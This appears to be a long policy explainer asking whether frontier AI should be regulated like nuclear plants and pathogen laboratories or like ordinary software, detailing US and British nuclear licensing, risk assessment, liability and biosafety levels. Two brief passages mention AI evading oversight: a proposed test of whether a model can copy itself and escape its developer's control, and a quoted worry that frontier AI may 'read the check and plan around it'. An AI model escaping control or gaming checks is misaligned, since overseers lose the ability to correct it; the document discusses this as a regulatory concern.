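# Should frontier AI be regulated like nuclear facilities and high-containment laboratories, or like general-purpose software?

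## What the question asks, and the argument in outline

A company needs a government licence before it can run a nuclear power plant, and a laboratory must meet the safety standards for the deadliest pathogens before it can work with them. A company can sell a word processor without anyone's permission, and customers can sue if the program does damage. The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) is also software, and for years the law treated it that way. Since 2023, a number of company heads, legislators and researchers have argued that it should instead be regulated like nuclear plants and high-containment laboratories, because a failure could hurt people on a comparable scale. Some of their opponents doubt that the harm could be that large. Others accept that it could but think the comparison fails for other reasons, for instance because AI is too easy to copy or too hard to measure.

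*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the systems that developers build on them. OpenAI's GPT-4 was frontier AI in the spring of 2023 but no longer is. People use the term in two ways, as Toner and Fist noted after running workshops on its legal definition in 2023. Some mean whatever is at the cutting edge, so a model drops out of the class when better ones overtake it. Others mean any model above a certain level of risk, so a model stays in the class however far it falls behind. Toner and Fist preferred the first definition, even though risk is the reason for regulating, because the cutting edge is where governments know least about what is coming.

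*General-purpose* means usable for a very wide range of tasks that the maker does not choose in advance. A large language model, which learns from an enormous body of text, can translate a letter, complete a computer program and answer questions about chemistry, whereas the AI model AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins. *Dual-use* means useful for beneficial ends and also for seriously harmful ones. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* discusses Mythos, a general-purpose model so good at finding flaws in software that in 2026 its developer gave it only to selected partners responsible for critical software. Defenders can use this skill to find and patch flaws, but attackers can also use it to find and exploit them. The article points out that a developer that holds a model back for this reason has already conceded that some capabilities are too consequential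 for an ordinary product launch.

Frontier AI is dual-use, like reactors and pathogen research, but unlike them it is also general-purpose, and people use it for everyday tasks such as drafting speeches. This accounts for much of the difficulty in deciding how to regulate it, because the harm it might do suggests a comparison with nuclear plants, while the range of its ordinary uses suggests one with word processors.

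### Four choices that separate the regimes

Most of the differences that matter here between nuclear law, laboratory safety rules and software law come from four choices. A legislature has to decide whether people need permission in advance, who has to prove what, what exactly the law regulates, and what happens after an accident.

Under *prior approval*, an activity or product is forbidden until an authority permits it. Under *after-the-fact liability*, anyone may go ahead, but whoever causes harm must pay or face punishment. Senator Lindsey Graham gave an example of each at a Senate hearing in May 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Two friends cannot decide one morning to build a nuclear power plant, because they would first need a license from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They can make a ladder, though there are standards for ladders, and someone who falls off a bad one can sue.

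The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin, as it often is for a new AI model. A model that nobody understands would be released if the regulator had to prove it dangerous, but held back if the company had to prove it safe. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, want companies to have to prove safety for the riskiest systems, as drug makers, aircraft makers and nuclear operators do, because the risks are high and the industry has far more technical expertise than the regulator. The company would present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The regulator would probe the evidence and decide how much risk is acceptable.

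The law can regulate a site, an activity, a product or a use. A nuclear licence covers a plant at a particular place. Rules on dangerous pathogens cover activities, such as possessing or transferring them. An aviation authority approves a product, such as a new aircraft. A rule on how employers may screen job applicants covers a use, whatever software the employer runs. Frontier AI could be regulated in any of these ways, because a developer trains a model in a data centre and then has a product to sell, which customers put to their own uses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, adds a fifth option, which is to regulate the large company itself. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, because their risky products change too quickly for rules on each product to keep up.

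The simplest way to handle accidents is for the injured person to sue the maker. Nuclear law has special rules on who pays. A regulator that grants licences can also revoke them, and Graham thought the prospect of going out of business would be a good incentive to "do it right".

A legislature can make these choices separately, so "like nuclear" may mean several things. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, aims to treat AI as the US treats nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, but it does not propose a licence. It borrows a graded scale of hazards from nuclear safety and laboratory biosafety levels, and it would station federal examiners inside the leading companies.

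### Where the comparison came from

Scholars had been comparing AI with nuclear technology for years before 2023, but licensing became a prominent public proposal at that May hearing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the senators that the government might consider licences and tests for models above a threshold of capabilities. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specifics, Altman proposed a new agency that could grant and withdraw licences, tests that a model must pass before deployment (one would check whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control), and audits by independent experts. Altman thought a *compute threshold*, a quantity of training computation above which a legal duty applies, would be the easiest to write. He thought a list of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents, would be harder to write but more accurate.

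Graham used the example of a nuclear plant, but others that day suggested different models. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology, cited the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, as a model. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, not for the technology itself.

Six days later OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post by Altman and two colleagues about future systems far more capable than any that then existed. It named nuclear energy and synthetic biology as technologies too dangerous for a purely reactive approach. It proposed an international authority, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful projects, require audits and restrict deployment. The post rejected licences and audits as burdensome for systems below a high capability threshold, and it described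 the risks of 2023 systems as comparable to those of "other Internet technologies". It therefore recommended something close to the nuclear regime for later models and something close to the software regime for current ones.

The fullest early case for licensing came that July, from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with 24 authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It starts from three problems:

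- Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed, even after release.
- Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is out.
- Models spread quickly, through open release, imitation or theft.

If all this is right, rules for hospitals, banks and other sensitive sectors will miss part of the danger, because the person who does the harm may be a criminal outside any regulated sector. The white paper therefore recommends action from development onwards. It starts with safety standards and reporting duties and considers several ways to enforce them, up to a licence for deployment and possibly another for development. The reason for a development licence is that thieves may take a model before its release, and that companies use models internally before the public sees them. The white paper cites two precedents for requiring approval this early. Experimental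 aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and the US Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who hold certain dangerous organisms and toxins to register and submit to inspection.

The proposal came with caveats. Anderljung and colleagues thought that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have dangerous capabilities, and that licensing them might impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. They also warned that early rules could become fixed before anyone understood the technology, and that regulation could strengthen the leading companies. Altman likewise told the Senate that licences were meant for future systems rather than existing ones.

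Three years later, some advocates say the condition has been met. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen allied organisations wrote to Senate leaders that the most advanced systems now present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent examination of models before deployment. In October, a former safety lead at OpenAI said that releases of frontier models should have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

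### What an analogy can do

Critics of the comparison usually point to the differences between AI and nuclear technology. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), these differences matter more than the similarities. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

Hatz (2025) offers a partial answer in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Hatz searched scholarly databases and the web for English-language works that draw on nuclear history or institutions to make recommendations about AI, and found 43. They fall into four problem areas: how societies first try to govern a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. These works repeatedly mention the differences that critics list: AI is intangible,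 it changes fast, private companies dominate it, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement on its risks.

Hatz's main finding is that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases are not closely similar. Nuclear history gives scholars a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry under extreme risk. They can learn from policies that failed, and from policies that worked for uranium but would not work for AI. The history also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered international control of atomic energy.

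That is a fair defence of the scholarship, but it gives less support to anyone who wants to license AI developers as governments license reactor operators. That would transfer a policy from one domain to another, and Hatz accepts that direct transfer requires close similarity. The advocate of strict regulation still has to show that frontier AI resembles a reactor or a pathogen laboratory in the respects that make licensing work.

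Hatz calls the literature on domestic safety regulation, the area closest to this question, "quite optimistic". Its writers think that AI regulation can build on proven methods from nuclear power, aviation and medicine. Developers would show in advance that risks stay below fixed limits, report accidents and near misses, and be overseen by an outside expert body. Because AI models are opaque, most of the writers would adapt these methods rather than copy them. The way Hatz chose the works is a reason to discount this optimism somewhat. The review excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case and works that make no recommendations, which are the kinds that someone who rejects the whole comparison is likely to write.

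### The argument in six premises

One argument that governments should require approval before companies build or release frontier AI depends on such AI resembling a reactor or a pathogen laboratory in certain respects.

1. The possible harm is catastrophic.
2. After-the-fact remedies can neither deter that harm nor repair it.
3. The danger arises at an identifiable place and stage.
4. Regulators can measure the danger well enough to license.
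5. Neither copying nor developers elsewhere defeat control over licensed developers.
6. The safety gained is worth the cost.

Premises 1 and 2 are the reasons for abandoning the software regime. Premises 3 to 5 are the reasons to think licensing could work. That is easier to believe for reactors, which stay where they are built, than for AI models, which can be copied and downloaded. Premise 1 does not imply that a catastrophe is likely. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately defined frontier AI as models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, so that regulators could act before anyone knows which models do.

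Very few critics reject all six premises. Sceptics about catastrophe reject premise 1. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low. Toner and Fist reported much disagreement among experts about whether or when the gravest risks would arise.

People who trust the courts and the insurance market to keep AI developers careful question premise 2. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, said that making companies answer for the consequences of their decisions "can be the most powerful tool of all". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explores whether insurers could do some of a regulator's work by influencing how carefully AI developers behave. By contrast, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) interprets international nuclear liability treaties as implying that private insurance alone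 cannot cover losses of that size.

In 2023, IBM denied premise 3. If AI is a tool, the danger arises where somebody uses it, and the rules should apply there. Lorica similarly favors applying existing laws to AI applications by default, sector by sector. The Carnegie Endowment shares the worry about frontier development but doubts that the model is the right thing to regulate, so it focuses on regulating the company.

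Some people who would otherwise welcome regulation dispute premise 4. Toner and Fist thought it was too early to make tests compulsory when experts had not agreed on a set, and preferred to start with a register of large models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still lists the lack of standard capability thresholds as a gap, and Lorica asks who would decide that a model is safe enough. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, take the opposite view, that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

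The objection to premise 5 comes mostly from people who know the nuclear comparison well. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that tens of firms in many countries develop AI. A nuclear chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can keep out of most people's hands. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* finds no equivalent input for AI, though computing power comes closest. Defenders of *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, have a further objection, which also bears on premise 6. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety that the restrictions are meant to provide.

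Advocates of free markets object mainly to premise 6. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock name the libertarian writer Adam Thierer among those who would leave AI to the market. Other people doubt the premise because they fear that the largest companies would shape the rules and be the only ones able to afford to comply with them.

A writer can also doubt a premise and still support licensing. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that durable oversight of the most powerful systems will need licensing by statute, because a contract binds only those who sign it and a laboratory facing a costly stop can move its work abroad. But it warns that the oversight mechanisms it draws on developed within one country's borders, for slower technologies whose risks people could describe in advance and mostly undo. It adds that frontier AI may be able to "read the check and plan around it".

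## How nuclear facilities are regulated

Since 1954, private companies in the United States have been allowed to own nuclear reactors if they hold a licence. The Atomic Energy Act of that year requires the regulator to make sure that licensed plants give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define adequate protection, and left the regulator to work out what the phrase meant in practice, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history.

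The first regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, also had the job of promoting nuclear power. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has described itself as having "only one mission", to adequately protect the public and the environment. Since the ADVANCE Act of 2024, the NRC must also regulate efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting nuclear energy. Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026) write in *Nuclear power's new rule book* that the agency's mission had never explicitly included such a requirement before.

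### From application to operation

Long Mott Energy plans to build four reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. The NRC issued a construction permit for them on 9 November 2026, on an 18-month schedule. August (2026), in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*, quotes the agency's statement that the permit "does not authorize operation". Running the reactors will require a separate licence.

This older, two-step route comes from Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, which dates from 1956, and almost every American plant has followed it. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) explains how it works. To get a construction permit, a company must show in detail that the site is suitable but needs only a general description of the reactor. It usually applies for the operating licence while it builds, and it must have that licence before it loads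 fuel. The NRC may therefore demand expensive changes to a plant that the company has nearly finished.

Part 52, which the NRC added in 1989, reduces that danger by combining the two permissions in one licence. The licence lists inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass before anyone loads fuel. The NRC can also certify a vendor's whole reactor design once, so that later applicants can rely on the certificate instead of arguing the same points again. Part 53 has offered a third route since 29 April 2026. It suits reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant, for which many of the older requirements make little sense.

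On every route, the applicant has to prove that its reactor is safe. It submits analyses and test data, and NRC staff question them, often at length. The National Academies put the cost of preparing an application at many hundreds of millions of dollars, plus tens of millions in fees to the NRC, which recovers more than 90 percent of its budget from such fees. When the start-up Oklo did not adequately answer the staff's requests for information about its small reactor, the NRC ended the review without having to show that the reactor was dangerous. In October 2026 the NRC eased this burden somewhat by letting applicants rely on earlier government approvals of demonstration reactors, but they must still account for any differences between the demonstration and the commercial plant.

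People outside the NRC's staff also examine applications. Independent experts on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advise the commissioners on hazards. Under a rule described in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee concentrates its reviews on novel designs and the most important safety questions. Local residents and other interested parties can challenge an application before a panel of administrative judges, then appeal to the commissioners and possibly to a federal court. These hearings have often taken years. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), a rule due to take effect in early December starts hearings while the staff are still reviewing the application and is meant to finish most of them within about a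 year. The rule does not change the safety standards.

### Operating under a licence

An operating licence initially lasts 40 years and comes with a long list of conditions called technical specifications. These include how hot the coolant may get and how many emergency generators must be working. If a generator breaks down, the operator has a fixed time to repair it. If it misses that deadline, it must shut the reactor down without waiting for an order from the NRC.

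The NRC also keeps its own inspectors at each plant full time. These resident inspectors watch tests and repairs and can enter the control room unannounced. Operators must report an emergency to the NRC within an hour, and lesser events within four or eight hours, depending on severity. For many events, they must also send a written account of the causes within 60 days. The NRC publishes these accounts so operators can learn about problems at other plants, such as a sticking valve.

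When an operator breaks the rules, the NRC can fine it, or change, suspend or revoke its licence. In March 1987 the agency ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed shut for about two years. The NRC rarely issues such orders, but it regularly imposes smaller sanctions.

The NRC can also order physical changes to a licensed plant, which it calls backfits. If adequate protection requires the change, the NRC can order it regardless of cost. Otherwise the NRC must show that the safety benefit is substantial and justifies the cost. The company therefore bears the burden of proof before it gets a licence, but afterwards the burden falls largely on the NRC if the agency wants more safety than the licence requires.

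### Design-basis accidents and defence in depth

Engineers in the 1950s could not calculate how likely a reactor accident was because they had little operating experience and no method for doing so. Instead, they imagined particular severe accidents, called *design-basis accidents*, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and designed the plant to survive them. The classic example is the sudden break of the largest pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. The designer has to show that emergency pumps would keep the fuel from overheating even if the plant lost outside power and one important safety component failed at the same time.

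Regulators judge a plant by how much radiation would reach people outside it in an accident. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) says that under Part 53, a person at the edge of the plant's exclusion zone must not receive more than 25 rem in two hours during a design-basis accident. That is about forty times the average American's yearly dose from all sources.

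Since designers may have overlooked something, regulators also require *defence in depth*, several separate barriers so that no single failure causes an accident. In an ordinary reactor, ceramic pellets hold most of the radioactive material. The pellets sit inside metal tubes, the tubes inside a steel vessel, and the vessel inside a thick concrete containment building. Defence in depth also covers duplicate pumps, trained operators and evacuation plans, which are useful only if the earlier layers have failed. Under Part 53, an applicant may count its reactor's natural properties, such as fuel that tolerates very high temperatures, as part of this defence. For accidents beyond the design basis, it may not rely on any single piece of engineered equipment, human action or procedure.

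The accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 showed why both ideas matter. A pump failed, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. About half of the reactor core melted. Designers had prepared for a more dramatic accident, such as a large pipe breaking, but the containment building still held and very little radiation escaped.

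### Probabilistic risk assessment

*Probabilistic risk assessment* estimates how often accidents will happen at a plant, rather than only listing possible ones, by combining the failure rates of parts and barriers. The NRC's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* was the first to apply the method fully to American power reactors. Joslin and colleagues describe the method as based on three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

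The analyst begins with an event that could start an accident and follows what happens if each safeguard works or fails. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years. It has two emergency generators, and each fails on one occasion in 50. If the failures are independent, both fail on one occasion in 2,500. Suppose too that workers fail to restore power before the fuel overheats one time in ten. The frequency of core damage by this route is then

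0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 = 0.000002 per year,

or once in 500,000 years. The analyst does the same for every other sequence anyone has thought of and adds up the results to get the plant's *core damage frequency*. Further stages of the analysis estimate how often radioactive material would escape from the containment building and how many people it would harm.

The hardest part of this estimate is establishing that the generators fail independently. If a single cause, such as a flood or contaminated fuel, disables both generators on one occasion in 500, the double failure becomes six times as likely, and core damage by this route happens about once in 83,000 years. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators at the reactors that went on to melt down. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to some cables,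 and the fire disabled many safety systems that were supposed to back each other up.

The method also needs data. For ordinary reactors, analysts can draw on decades of records of pumps, valves and human mistakes. Joslin and colleagues point out that new types of reactor have no such records, so the classical method is not adequate for them. They suggest simulating how parts fail, or assuming that a part will fail if its reliability is unknown. Even for familiar reactors, the estimates are less certain than they appear. In 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the 1975 study's executive summary, after outside reviewers found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. But the study had also identified small leaks and operator errors as major sources of risk, and the accident at Three Mile Island weeks later supported this finding.

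### How safe is safe enough

The official inquiries into Three Mile Island urged the NRC to state how much risk it was accepting, which it had never done. In 1980 its advisory committee produced a trial set of goals, including a target of no more than one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The committee also proposed separate limits on releases of radioactive material after a melt. It reasoned that nobody could show with much confidence that melts were far rarer than one per 10,000 years, given sabotage, earthquakes and unforeseen combinations of failures. It was therefore safer to require good containment as well than to rely on a very low estimate of the chance of a melt.

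The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986. The general aim is that nuclear power should not add significantly to the risks people already face. The NRC sets out two numerical objectives:

- For an average person living close to a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people living in the wider area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

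Percentages of background risk are hard to use in designing a plant, so engineers work with simpler limits. The main one, according to a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Kadak, 2008), is a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A second limit, usually 1 in 100,000, applies to a large release that happens before people can evacuate. Kadak puts the average American's risk of dying of cancer at about 2 in 1,000 per year, so the cancer objective, which is 0.1 percent of that risk, is 2 in a million. A plant that damages its core once in 10,000 years meets this objective as long as the accident gives nearby residents no more than a 2 percent chance of a fatal cancer.

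A limit of 1 in 10,000 sounds strict, but the United States has 94 reactors. If each of them were exactly at the limit, the expected number of core-damage events would be

94 × 0.0001 = 0.0094 per year,

which is about one every 106 years across the country. The chance of at least one in the next 20 years would be about 17 percent. Most operators calculate a lower frequency for their own plants. A core-damage event also need not hurt anyone outside the plant, as Three Mile Island showed.

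Experience cannot confirm the figure very precisely. By the end of 2025, the industry had almost 4,000 years of reactor operating experience, according to Balch's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026). At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, we would expect 0.4 core-damage events in that time, and there has been one at a large commercial plant, Three Mile Island. If the true rate were ten times higher, we would expect four, but the chance of seeing no more than one would still be about 9 percent. Confidence in reactor safety therefore has to come mostly from engineering analysis of the parts, with the accident record as a weak check.

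The goals do not bind operators. In a decision on revising the policy, the NRC told its staff to state plainly that the goals are "goals" and not limits. A plant does not automatically lose its licence for missing them, and it must still comply with all the ordinary rules if it meets them. In practice, the goals matter most when the NRC decides whether a backfit is worth ordering.

### The British safety case

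Britain puts more of the work on the operator. The government set up a licensing system in 1959, two years after a fire at the Windscale reactor spread radioactive material across northern England. An operator needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The licence has 36 standard conditions, most of them short. One requires the operator to have adequate arrangements for producing safety cases, and another requires it to review them periodically. The operator normally does a full review every ten years. The British system is one of the oldest working models for the safety cases that Anderljung and Korinek would require of AI companies.

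A British operator's safety case uses design-basis accidents and probabilistic risk assessment, as an American company's would. But the British regulator publishes principles for judging the safety case, whereas the NRC has traditionally published detailed requirements. The British operator therefore has more freedom to choose how to achieve safety, but it must explain its choices more fully.

A British operator must also reduce risk *as low as reasonably practicable*. The phrase comes from a 1949 court case about a coal miner killed when a mine roadway collapsed. The court held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose an extra pump would cost £1.5 million and prevent £1 million worth of expected harm. An American cost-benefit test would reject the pump, but a British operator would probably have to install it, because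 a cost of 1.5 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. For someone outside the site, the highest risk of death the regulator would normally tolerate is 1 in 10,000 per year. At 1 in a million, its inspectors need not press for further reductions. Between the two, the operator must keep looking for improvements.

The weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official inquiry found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. A safety case is therefore reliable only if the regulator challenges it well, which requires engineers who understand the plant about as well as the operator's engineers do.

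### Who pays after an accident

When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, insurers would not cover the worst accidents, and manufacturers would not build reactors without that insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with this by guaranteeing some compensation and capping liability. Congress has renewed it several times, most recently in 2024, when it extended the act to the end of 2065.

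Compensation for nuclear accidents comes from two layers of funding. Each large plant must buy $500 million of private insurance from a pool of insurers. If damages exceed that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus 5 percent for legal costs, in annual instalments of at most about $25 million per reactor. With 94 reactors, the two layers total about $16 billion. The insurance covers suppliers and designers as well as the operator, and victims of a very serious accident do not have to prove negligence. Nobody is liable for damages above that total. The Price-Anderson Act commits Congress to consider further compensation but does not fix a sum.

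Reddy argues in a blog post on insurance and AI that the Price-Anderson system makes plants safer. Without it, a company facing damages far larger than its assets would gain little from extra spending on safety, since it would go bankrupt either way. Under the system, each operator has a reason to watch the others because it may have to pay for their accidents. The insurers also send engineers to inspect plants and recommend improvements.

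The inspections are a benefit, but the financial incentive looks weaker than Reddy suggests. An operator that causes an accident contributes the same amount per reactor to the second layer as every other operator, and the cap protects it from any further liability. The larger financial threat to the operator is losing the plant. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while cleaning up the wrecked reactor cost about $1 billion. The $16 billion would also not cover the worst accidents. In 2016, the Japanese government estimated that Fukushima would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, including compensation, decontamination and dismantling.

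### Inspection by other operators

Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Reddy attributes this partly to their shared insurance payments. A bigger reason was probably that the companies expected another serious accident at any plant to turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this shared risk.

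Every two years or so, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes engineers and managers from other companies' plants. Team members watch people at work, compare what they see with the industry's best practice rather than the legal minimum, and grade the plant from 1 to 5. INPO also accredits training programmes and circulates lessons from accidents and near misses.

INPO cannot fine a company or shut a plant, so it relies on embarrassment and financial pressure. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others at a private annual meeting, and a bad grade can raise a company's property insurance premiums. The NRC's powers reinforce this pressure. At Peach Bottom, INPO had criticised the management for years with little effect. After the NRC shut the plant in 1987, INPO's president wrote a scathing letter to the company's board, and the two top executives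 soon left.

INPO keeps its peer inspection reports and grades confidential so that staff will speak frankly, but this means the public cannot tell whether a plant is improving or whether INPO is too lenient with its members. Peer inspection has also had unusually favourable conditions, because the operators run similar machines, do not compete much with one another, and must all satisfy the same regulator.

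### Three decades of building, and the current overhaul

The safety goals came more than thirty years after the Atomic Energy Act, and accidents prompted many of the changes made between the two and since. Browns Ferry led to strict fire rules. Three Mile Island led to better control rooms, realistic training simulators, compulsory emergency planning and the creation of INPO. After the Chernobyl explosion of 1986, operators around the world created an international counterpart to INPO. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators in case an accident disabled all their other equipment.

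The current changes mostly go the other way. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to finish revising all its regulations within 18 months, as the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* sets out. The order also sought decisions on new reactors within 18 months, when such decisions had often taken several years. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reports that in March 2026 officials still expected to have the rules ready by the deadline of 23 November. They missed that deadline, and Murphy's *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026) reports that Nieh expected the work to continue well into 2027.

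Several of the largest changes are therefore still proposals in December 2026. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) covers those on licence renewals and sites, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (Nuclear News, 2026) covers those on radiation doses, and *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) covers those on event reports. The planned dates below come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), current as of 1 September.

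| Subject | Rule in force | Proposed rule | Planned final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal of operating licences | 20 years at a time | 40 years at a time | February 2027 |
| Radiation doses | Fixed limits, and doses as low as reasonably achievable below them | The same limits, without the further duty | February 2027 |
| Sites under Parts 50 and 52 | Prescriptive criteria written with large plants in mind | More flexible criteria, with denser areas allowed if an assessment of risks and benefits justifies it | February 2027 |
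| Reports of events short of an emergency | Within four or eight hours | Revised reporting requirements | March 2027 |

The long-running dispute over whether nuclear rules had become too strict is about costs. Joslin and colleagues raise a narrower legal problem. Defence in depth adds safeguards in case the safety analysis is wrong, so a cost-benefit calculation that assumes the analysis is right will often show that the last safeguard costs more than it is worth. The NRC must now be efficient, so it may find such safeguards harder to defend. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges rather than the agency have the final say on what "efficient" means, and Joslin and colleagues expect them to require cost-benefit analysis.

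Murphy reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, criticized the president's orders for compromising the NRC's independence, partly because the agency must now submit regulatory changes to the White House for approval. Nieh rejected this, saying that the NRC still makes its own decisions and will take longer than 18 months if safety requires it. Joslin and colleagues think it is an overstatement to say that making the NRC less independent would inevitably reduce safety, since the Environmental Protection Agency has always answered to the president and has saved many lives. But they also warn that the good record of existing reactors does not show that new ones will be safe, because both the technology and the rules are changing. The accident record will not settle the matter soon, because even if the changes made core damage ten times as likely as the 1-in-10,000 figure, the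 country would expect only about one such event per decade.

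## How high-containment biological laboratories are regulated

The rules for an American laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens depend on the organism, the experiment and who funds the work. No single agency licenses all such laboratories in the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every commercial reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes a mixture of federal law, federal guidance and self-governance, with no overarching federal law that carries enforceable penalties. It identifies the Federal Select Agent Program as a partial exception, since the program covers only certain organisms and toxins.

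### The four biosafety levels

A *biosafety level* (BSL) is one of four graded sets of laboratory precautions, matched to the danger of the organism and the work. Each level adds to the precautions of the level below. Some AI companies have modelled safety levels for their products on this scale. The examples below draw on charts from the University of Richmond and North Dakota State University's *Summary of Recommended Biosafety Levels for Infectious Agents*, and on Florida State University's description of BSL-4.

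| Level | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Ordinary bench, laboratory coat and gloves, a sink |
| BSL-2 | *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin infections | Restricted access, warning signs, self-closing doors, and ventilated cabinets for work that may splash or create a mist |
| BSL-3 | The bacterium that causes tuberculosis | Two sets of doors, air that flows inwards, and cabinets for all open work with the organism |
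| BSL-4 | Marburg virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, in a separate building or isolated zone with specialised ventilation |

The biggest change comes between BSL-2 and BSL-3. Organisms at BSL-2 mostly infect laboratory workers through cuts, splashes or swallowing, so gloves and care with needles prevent most accidents. BSL-3 laboratories handle organisms that people can catch by breathing, such as the bacteria that cause tuberculosis, so the building also has to control the air. The room can then contain whatever escapes from the cabinet, which is a form of defence in depth.

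According to Lab Manager, a trade publication, a risk assessment determines the biosafety level, which can change for the same organism with the procedure, the volume and the concentration. The assessor first considers how the organism infects people, how small a dose causes disease, how severe the disease is, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. The assessor then looks at the procedure, since spinning a sample in a centrifuge or spraying it at an animal can put the organism into the air. These two steps give a provisional level. The assessor then considers how well trained the staff are and whether the equipment works, and a biosafety officer or committee reviews the result. For example, a hospital laboratory may handle a patient's sputum at BSL-2 if the work creates no mist, but it needs BSL-3 to grow tuberculosis bacteria from the same sample.

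Experts can disagree about which biosafety level (BSL) a virus requires. Shi Zhengli, who led research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, told the journal *Science* in 2020 that her laboratory had worked at both BSL-2 and BSL-3. Some American virologists thought BSL-2 was too low for such viruses.

### Guidance that binds through grants

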